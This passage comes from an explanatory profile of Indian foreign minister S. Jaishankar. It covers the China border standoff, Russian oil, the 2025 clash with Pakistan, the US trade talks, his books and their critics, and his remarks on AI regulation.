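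Jaishankar and Wang met in Moscow that September and agreed on five points, most importantly that the troops should disengage quickly, but disengaging took four years. Army commanders negotiated the withdrawals one place at a time, alongside talks between diplomats, and by September 2022 the two sides had separated at Galwan, Pangong Lake, Gogra and Hot Springs. At several of these places they created buffer zones that neither army patrols. China would not settle the remaining two, Demchok and the Depsang plains, where Jaishankar had dealt with a much smaller standoff as ambassador.

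His main contribution was probably to insist, at almost every meeting with Chinese officials, that relations could not be normal while the border was not. Beijing wanted to put the border in its "appropriate place" and proceed with the rest of the relationship. India restricted Chinese investment, banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and did not restore direct flights. But it left most trade unrestricted, and imports from China rose to record levels, so the pressure on Beijing was limited.

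On 21 October 2024 India announced an arrangement with China that let Indian patrols return to Depsang and Demchok. Neither government published the terms. Two days later Modi held his first full meeting with Xi Jinping in five years, at a summit in Kazan, Russia. Jaishankar said that India had gone back to where things stood in 2020. That was roughly true of patrolling in those two areas, but the buffer zones elsewhere remained, and each side still had tens of thousands of extra troops there.

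The opposition accused the government throughout of hiding a loss of territory. The accusation gained some support in January 2023, when a police officer in Ladakh wrote in a paper that India no longer had a presence at 26 of 65 patrol points. Other critics thought India gave up its best bargaining position in February 2021 by withdrawing troops from heights above Pangong before China had agreed to anything at Depsang.

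Jaishankar replied that China had massed the troops in breach of written agreements, and that Modi had sent the Indian army to face them. In December 2024 he told parliament that the restrictions in the buffer zones were temporary, bound both sides and could be revisited. He was less persuasive in a 2023 interview, when he asked whether India, as the smaller economy, was supposed to pick a fight with the bigger one. Rahul Gandhi, the most prominent Congress leader, called this cowardice. Jaishankar's remark reasonably described why India had chosen to wait, but it was awkward coming from a minister whose government presented itself as tougher on China than its predecessors.

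### Russian oil and the war in Ukraine

India had bought very little Russian oil before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. As European buyers withdrew, Russia offered discounts, and within about two years it supplied more than a third of India's imported crude. India abstained on the main United Nations resolutions condemning the invasion, while calling for talks. It depended on Russia for much of its military equipment and did not want to push Moscow closer to Beijing.

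Jaishankar became the policy's best-known defender. In Washington in April 2022, he said that India probably bought less Russian energy in a month than Europe did in an afternoon. At a conference in Slovakia that June, he responded to a suggestion that India would one day need European help against China and should earn it by supporting Europe over Ukraine. He said that India's difficulties with China predated the war and that Europe had not rushed to help. He added that Europe had to "grow out of the mindset" that its problems were the world's problems but the world's problems were not Europe's.

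Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, quoted the remark at the Munich Security Conference in February 2023 and said that Jaishankar had a point. But he added that it would not be Europe's problem alone if the law of the strong prevailed in international relations. This was a better answer than most Jaishankar received. Scholz could accept Jaishankar's complaint about European selfishness and still argue that an invasion threatens weaker states everywhere. That argument is relevant to India, which has a border that a stronger neighbour disputes.

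Ukraine's foreign minister at the time, Dmytro Kuleba, objected more directly that India could buy discounted Russian oil because Ukrainians were dying. Jaishankar answered that a government with poor consumers had a duty to get them the best price it could. Critics in India doubted how much of the saving reached consumers, since pump prices barely fell and refiners made large profits, partly by selling diesel to Europe. When the European Union's foreign policy chief proposed acting against those sales in 2023, Jaishankar told him to read the EU's regulations, under which crude refined in another country no longer counted as Russian. He was right about the regulations, which the EU later changed.

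His comparison with Europe was fair in the spring of 2022, but it weakened that December, when the EU stopped most seaborne imports of Russian crude while India's were growing. A stronger defence was that Western governments had not wanted Russian oil to leave the market, because prices would have soared. They had capped its price instead, and in 2024 the US ambassador to India said openly that Washington had wanted somebody to buy it.

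Modi set the wider policy, and Jaishankar mostly supplied the arguments for it. Modi told Vladimir Putin in September 2022 that this was not an era of war, and visited both Moscow and Kyiv in the summer of 2024. Companies, some of them private, bought the Russian oil. The government could have discouraged them but chose not to.

### The May 2025 conflict with Pakistan

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. Air combat, drone attacks and missile strikes continued until the two countries stopped firing on 10 May.

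A video then circulated in which Jaishankar said India had told Pakistan "at the start of the operation" that it was hitting terrorist infrastructure, not the military, so Pakistan's army could stay out of it. Rahul Gandhi called informing Pakistan at the start of the attack a crime, and asked who had authorised it and how many aircraft India had lost as a result.

The ministry replied that Gandhi was misrepresenting the remark and that the message went out after the strikes had begun. The evidence favours the ministry. India's director general of military operations had already said publicly that he tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him, and India had publicly announced the same limits on its targets within about an hour. Jaishankar's loose wording allowed Gandhi's reading, but nobody has produced a warning sent before the strikes.

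Gandhi's question about aircraft was more serious. At the end of May, India's top military officer acknowledged that India had lost some aircraft, without saying how many. An Indian defence attaché said at a seminar in June that the losses happened because political leaders had told the air force not to attack military sites or air defences. India's embassy in Jakarta said reports had taken his words out of context. If the attaché was right, the restraint Jaishankar described led to the loss of aircraft, but the instruction would have come from Modi and the security committee, not from the foreign minister.

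The other dispute was over who brought about the ceasefire. President Donald Trump announced it before either country did, and has since repeatedly claimed credit for it, saying he achieved it partly by threatening to withhold trade. India has refused outside mediation with Pakistan since the 1970s, so accepting his claim would have meant giving up that position as well as the credit. Jaishankar told parliament in July 2025 that Modi and Trump had not spoken between 22 April and 17 June, and that nobody had linked the fighting to trade. By his account, other governments called on 10 May to say that Pakistan was ready to stop. India answered that Pakistan's military should make the request itself, which it did that afternoon.

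Both governments were probably describing some of the same telephone calls. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Jaishankar and to Pakistan's army chief that day, and American officials pressed both sides and carried messages between them. Most people would call that a kind of mediation, but India uses the word only when an outsider helps to settle the terms, and there is little evidence that the United States did so. Rubio announced talks at a neutral site, but they never took place. Pakistan, by contrast, thanked Trump and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize, and its relations with Washington improved while India's worsened.

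### Tariffs and the trade talks with Washington

Modi and Trump opened negotiations on a trade agreement in February 2025, aiming to more than double trade between their countries to $500 billion a year by 2030. That August the United States imposed a 25% tariff on most Indian goods, then added another 25% to penalize India for buying Russian oil. The combined 50% rate was among the highest any country faced.

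Jaishankar said that Americans who disliked buying refined products from India were free not to. He pointed out that China bought more Russian oil and had not received a similar penalty. He also said that India would protect its farmers and small producers in any deal. His opponents in Congress said that Modi's courtship of Trump had failed and that India was isolated. Jaishankar answered that no previous American president had conducted foreign policy so publicly, and that every country was having to adjust. This was true, but it did not explain why several of India's competitors had already obtained lower rates.

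In October 2025 Washington imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Indian refiners, which needed access to American banks and markets, cut their purchases that winter. Trump announced a trade deal in early February 2026 after a call with Modi and said India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil. The joint statement that followed did not mention such a promise, and Jaishankar avoided confirming one. The United States dropped the oil penalty and set its tariff at 18%. India was to cut or remove duties on American industrial goods and some farm products, according to EconoTimes' *Jaishankar Says Most India-U.S. Trade Deal Issues Are Settled* (2026), and Indian farmers' unions protested.

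On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. The 18% rate lost its legal basis, and the negotiators had to start redrafting. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, explains in Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress* (2026) that India cares less about the rate itself than about paying less than Bangladesh, Vietnam and other rivals. India could not tell whether it would do so until Washington had settled the rates for other countries. Free Press Journal's *India-US Trade Deal Likely To Retain Tariff Safeguard* reported that the draft would probably let either country adjust its commitments if the other changed the agreed duties, and that Washington was considering more tariffs, including some linked to Russia.

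Goyal's ministry runs these talks, and Jaishankar has mainly reported on them. In October he said they were in the "last mile" but nothing was final, according to IANS's *India-US trade deal in ‘last mile’, says EAM Jaishankar* (2026). On 14 November he put them near the "finishing line" and said many of the remaining issues were "not so much at our end", according to The Hitavada's *India-US trade pact approaching ‘finishing line’, says Jaishankar* (2026). Four days later the commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the two sides had more or less finalised every aspect but could not sign until the new American tariff rules were in place, according to webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026). He added that governments also wanted to know the outcome of pending American investigations into their trade practices.

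American negotiators visited India from 30 November to 2 December and left without signing a trade pact. The commerce ministry's account, reported in Business Standard's *India, US hold positive, forward-looking discussions on trade pact* (2026), gives no date for signing it. Goyal said on 3 December that the two countries had already finalised the deal more than once, but American law or policy had then changed. He thought Washington's new framework was now largely in place.

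Despite the dispute, Indian exporters sold $59.5 billion of goods to the United States between April and October 2026. That was about 14% more than a year earlier, although the 50% tariff was in force for two months of the earlier period. The next obvious occasion for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Modi is likely to attend and where he may meet Trump.

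## What do his books and speeches argue, and how have they been received?

Jaishankar has written two books as minister, *The India Way: Strategies for an Uncertain World* (2020) and *Why Bharat Matters* (2024). Both defend the government he belongs to, but *The India Way* is also a serious attempt to work out how India should deal with a stronger China, and much of what he has said since follows from it.

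He tried out the argument in a lecture in New Delhi in November 2019. According to the official transcript, the Consulate General of India, Vladivostok's *External Affairs Minister's speech at the 4th Ramnath Goenka Lecture* (2019), he began with the saying, usually credited to Einstein, that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results. He added a corollary about doing the same thing in different situations and expecting the same result. He was criticising the "Delhi dogma", broadly the habit of defending old positions after the reasons for them have gone. ISAS, the Singapore institute that C. Raja Mohan then directed, noted that many people welcomed the lecture's realism and some scholars wanted more of it. A reply in The Hindu called the lecture lucid and comprehensive but complained of "several empirical and conceptual issues".

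### The argument of *The India Way*

Jaishankar divides India's foreign policy since 1946 into six phases, each a response to a different global environment. According to the Indian news agency ANI (2019), he used the lecture to describe the years to 1962 as an "era of optimistic non-alignment". Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, kept the country out of both Cold War blocs until defeat by China exposed its weakness. India then spent a decade recovering and two decades asserting itself in South Asia. It turned defensive after the Soviet Union collapsed, and from about 2000 it balanced between the powers, a period that included the nuclear deal. Jaishankar found the sixth phase, under Modi, harder to label because the transition had only begun. He is fairly generous to earlier governments, since he treats their policies as responses to their circumstances.

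Jaishankar is less forgiving in the book. In a passage quoted in MyIndMakers' *Book Review of S. Jaishankar's The India Way*, he lists burdens that India still carries from its past: the partition of 1947 gave China more room in Asia, India began its economic reforms about fifteen years after China, and it took too long to decide whether to become a nuclear power. The nuclear delay shaped his career, since he later spent years in negotiations to deal with its consequences.

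Jaishankar thinks India has usually gained more from boldness than from caution. His main example is the 1998 nuclear tests, which brought sanctions but eventually led other countries to accept India's weapons. The example is a good one, although it is easier to identify successful gambles afterwards than in advance.

He draws a theory of statecraft from the Mahabharata, the Sanskrit epic about a war between two sets of cousins, the Pandavas and the Kauravas. The Pandavas have the smaller army and win with the help of the god Krishna. Jaishankar finds in the story most of the problems of modern diplomacy, including when to compromise, when to break a rule and how to control the public account of events. The main lesson he takes from it is that a weaker side can compensate by drawing on outside powers.

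Two minor characters serve as warnings. Krishna's brother Balarama goes on a pilgrimage to avoid the war and returns angry about a result he can no longer change. Rukmi, another warrior, overestimates how much both sides need him, and neither accepts him. Raja Mohan (2020), in *The Mirror of the Epic*, reads them as two versions of non-alignment, and welcomes the book as a call to study Indian traditions of statecraft alongside Western and Chinese ones. He had written the 1977 article on nuclear cartels with Jaishankar, so he was not a detached reviewer. Rukmi's mistake is also the main danger in Jaishankar's own strategy, which assumes that rival powers will keep courting India while it commits to none of them.

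### Strategic autonomy and multi-alignment

Strategic autonomy is the principle that India decides each foreign policy question for itself and is bound to no bloc. Jaishankar writes that India cannot give any other nation "a veto on its policy options", a line that Jyotirmai Singh highlights in a personal review. Multi-alignment means using that freedom to work closely with several rival powers at once, on different issues, without a formal alliance. A country that stayed out of everything, as Balarama did, could be autonomous but not multi-aligned. A typical case of multi-alignment is India's purchase of Russian oil while it deepened its defence ties with the United States.

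Jaishankar treats multi-alignment as a break with non-alignment, which he describes as a posture of abstention. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Autonomy and U.S.-Indian Relations* suggests that the newer vocabulary is partly "rhetoric catching up to reality". India's 1971 friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, signed while India still called itself non-aligned, gives this view some support.

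Jaishankar's case for multi-alignment starts from the premise that India will be unable to match China alone for many years. He rejects an alliance with the United States because it would limit India's choices. But Washington wants a stronger India as a check on China, and Beijing has some reason not to push India towards Washington, so India can gain from both, and from everyone else. He sums up the policy as "engage America, manage China, cultivate Europe, reassure Russia, bring Japan into play", followed by several tasks closer to home. He expects India to agree with many countries on some issues without agreeing fully with any of them.

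The strategy works best when relations between the great powers are moderately bad. If the United States and China came to terms, India would lose its leverage and they might cooperate at its expense. India would have to choose a side if they fought. Jaishankar made the same point at a conference in New Delhi on 4 October 2026, saying that other countries wanted US-China relations neither too hot nor too good, according to Open Magazine's *Jaishankar’s ‘Goldilocks’ Pitch* (2026).

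Americans have often found this exasperating. When a former commander of US Central Command said that countries such as India "have to decide" about China, Jaishankar replied that India should take "our side", meaning India's own. War on the Rocks, an American site on defence and foreign policy, recounts the exchange but argues that India makes more choices than its reputation suggests.

### Do the critics have a point?

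Ashley Tellis, an Indian-American strategist and longtime specialist in relations between the two countries, greatly admired *The India Way*. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Non-Allied Forever* (2021), he recommended it to American officials as proof that India would never be an ally. But he doubted Jaishankar's picture of the world, arguing that American power had survived Donald Trump's first term, that most of globalisation was still in place, and that it was debatable whether the spread of power amounted to multipolarity, a world with several great powers and no dominant one. He also thought the criticism of Nehru a little harsh, since India was very active abroad before 1962. He noted that the book's reasoning closely matched *Nonalignment 2.0*, a 2012 strategy paper by Indian thinkers to the left of Jaishankar, which also wanted India to keep as many options open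 as possible.

*Christophe Jaffrelot reviews “The India Way”*, by a French political scientist who studies Hindu nationalism, is much less friendly. Jaffrelot sees in the book a policy that "borders on opportunism" and rests on an ethnic nationalism that draws on Hindu culture. He thinks Jaishankar exaggerates the break with the past, because Nehru also avoided alliances and sought economic self-sufficiency. His most damaging objection is that Jaishankar writes at length about what India should do abroad but says little about how a country with slowing growth could afford it. Jaffrelot also calls it a gamble to assume that India is so indispensable that its partners will overlook its dealings with their adversaries.

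Jaishankar anticipated the complaint about contradictory friendships. He lists several of India's odder pairings, such as its membership of both the Quad (a group with the United States, Japan and Australia) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (which includes China and Russia), and tells readers to think of them as "calculus, not just as arithmetic". This explains why India wants both, but not why its partners should accept it. The United States did not, and imposed a tariff penalty on India over Russian oil. The strategy survived, since India kept its other partnerships and Washington eventually dropped the penalty, but Jaffrelot was right that it could be expensive.

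Jaishankar concedes the point about resources but doesn't really answer it. He describes India's emergence as a leading power as "a goal on the horizon" and accepts that success abroad depends on performance at home. He has since given the matter more attention. Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he called domestic programmes such as Atmanirbhar Bharat, the government's self-reliance campaign, "the building blocks of a foreign policy". This fills a gap in the book's argument, but it doesn't show whether the programmes are working.

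His view of the United States has held up better. Tellis, writing just after Joe Biden took office, said that much would depend on the next four years. Trump then returned, and by October 2026 Jaishankar was saying that America had "deliberately become a lonelier power". He was probably right that Washington would become less dependable. But the tariffs also showed how much it could still hurt India, which supports Tellis's view of American strength. Tellis went further in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, arguing that India was misguided to strive for multipolarity and to avoid an American alliance. Dhruva Jaishankar (2025), a foreign policy analyst and the minister's son, replied in *The Nimble Power* that this mischaracterised India's aims.

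Hall's *Interpretivism and the Analysis of India's Foreign Policy* is more detached. He treats the "Jaishankar doctrine" as something Jaishankar built from several inherited traditions of thought, which fits the family resemblances that Tellis and Jaffrelot noticed.

### What *Why Bharat Matters* adds

Jaishankar's second book, *Why Bharat Matters*, came out in January 2024, a few months before a general election. Bharat is the name for India in Hindi and several other Indian languages, and the constitution uses both names. The title follows the practice of Modi's government, which had begun to use Bharat more prominently in English.

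China is the book's main subject. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* counts 68 references to it in the index, against 62 for the United States and 19 for Russia, and notes that no other country has its own chapter. Jaishankar blames Nehru for ignoring warnings about China from his deputy, Vallabhbhai Patel, and for passing up a seat on the UN Security Council in 1955. The war of 1962 largely vindicated Patel, but the Security Council seat is a weaker example. Nehru told parliament in 1955 that nobody had made an offer. The Soviet premier had floated the idea privately, but a new permanent seat required a change to the UN Charter, which any existing permanent member could have blocked.

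This book draws on the Ramayana instead of the Mahabharata. In the Ramayana, the exiled prince Rama rescues his wife Sita from Ravana, the king of Lanka, with help from the monkey god Hanuman, who crosses the sea to find her and confronts Ravana in his court. Jaishankar had already called Krishna and Hanuman the world's greatest diplomats at a book launch in January 2023, as reported in ThePrint's *India’s strategic culture has to be based on Indian epics*. The change of epic also changes the tone. In *The India Way* he admired leaders who knew when to break rules, whereas here he presents Rama's reign as a model of a rules-based order.

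His account of the Modi years is mostly a list of successes. He says India has become a *Vishwa Mitra*, or friend of the world, rescues its citizens from crises abroad, and has repaired its relations with the United States. The sharpest review, The India Forum's *Bharat, That Was India* (2024), accuses him of treating everything before 2014 as a string of blunders and everything since as Modi's personal achievement. The reviewer points out that Jaishankar faults earlier governments for being both too Western and too anti-Western, and that he offers little evidence for the achievements he claims. The lessons he takes from the Ramayana, such as planning wisely and being careful of enemies, are common sense.

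The reviewer's best example is the nuclear deal. Jaishankar credits George W. Bush's administration and does not mention Manmohan Singh, whose negotiating team included Jaishankar. The omission is hard to defend as history, but politics may explain it, because the BJP had voted against Singh's government over the deal.

South Asian Voices (2024) is kinder. Its reviewer thinks Jaishankar now better appreciates how economics, culture and ideology affect relations between states, and praises him for looking ahead instead of dwelling on colonial humiliation, but finds him weak on the United Nations. Raja Mohan welcomed the book for starting an argument about Nehru. On the whole, the book does less than *The India Way* to answer the critics. It repeats, more strongly, the claim that 2014 was a turning point, which Jaffrelot had already questioned.

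### Artificial intelligence and the nuclear comparison

Jaishankar used to cite governments' past controls on dangerous technologies as a precedent. In December 2023 he spoke at the Global Technology Summit, which his ministry hosts with the think tank Carnegie India. ThePrint reported him saying that many technologies have downsides and need regulating, and that the world had responded in the past with "regimes, treaties and rules".

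His most concrete suggestions on AI come from an October 2025 speech to the Trust and Safety India Festival, a preparatory event for the AI summit that India was to host the following February. According to Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape*, he wanted India to build its own tools, frameworks and self-assessment protocols for responsible AI. He also said that the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, looked to India's public digital systems as a model. Self-assessment is a lighter form of control than the nuclear deal imposed, since that deal required India to admit international inspectors to its civil reactors.

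In New York in September 2026, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, he was mainly concerned with who would benefit from AI. He told a gathering of Global South countries that it must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). A few days later he and the Greek foreign minister, George Gerapetritis, chaired a session on AI and security at sea. Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026), an agency report, says he listed uses such as search and rescue, disaster response and spotting suspicious activity, then warned that AI could also help an attacker with reconnaissance and finding weak points. He cited a declaration from the recent New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The declaration calls for "democratic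 access" to AI resources and for secure systems, principles that almost any government could endorse.

He became more insistent in October. At the conference where he described the Goldilocks balance, he argued that AI was too consequential to leave to the market. In mid-October, Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026) relayed an NDTV report in which he called for regulation and inclusiveness. He said AI was hard to compare even with nuclear technology, because it has so many applications and will affect so many people.

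On 3 December 2026, back at the Global Technology Summit, he gave another reason. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) quotes him as saying "there's no Alamogordo moment, there's no Sputnik moment". The United States tested the first atomic bomb near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in 1945, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Governments and a few institutions closely controlled such breakthroughs. Companies now sell the important technologies, ordinary people use them, and open-source developers give them away. He pointed out that even the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, use AI.

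He called the result an "unstable equilibrium". The situation is unstable because new capabilities appear quickly and unevenly, and weaker players can use them to surprise stronger ones. But rivals soon find counters, so no country stays far enough ahead to dictate the international order. He concluded that India needs stronger capabilities of its own, reliable supply chains and partners it can trust. He made a similar argument in *The India Way*, and here he adds technology as another reason to expect a world of many powers.

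Nuclear controls depend on scarcity. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Few countries sold the equipment, so a suppliers' cartel of the kind Jaishankar wrote about in 1977 could set conditions for everyone else. Nobody can impose such conditions on AI software that anyone can download. If he is right, governments will have to rely more on rules about how people use AI and on defences against misuse, and the regulation he called for in October will be harder to enforce.

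He probably overstates the difference. The most capable AI systems still need data centres that few can afford and advanced chips that very few companies can make, and the United States already restricts exports of those chips. A cartel is quite possible at that end of the market, and India would again be among the buyers. Jaishankar seems aware of this, since he said in October that countries gain influence by controlling production and asked "who leverages what?" His point applies better to a militia using existing tools than to a government trying to build the best ones.

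### Honours

In January 2019 the government awarded Jaishankar the Padma Shri, India's fourth-highest civilian honour, for his work in the civil service. He became eligible only when he retired in 2018, because serving diplomats cannot receive it. A committee that the prime minister appoints each year recommends the recipients, so the award reflects the Modi government's high opinion of him. Modi brought him into the cabinet four months later.
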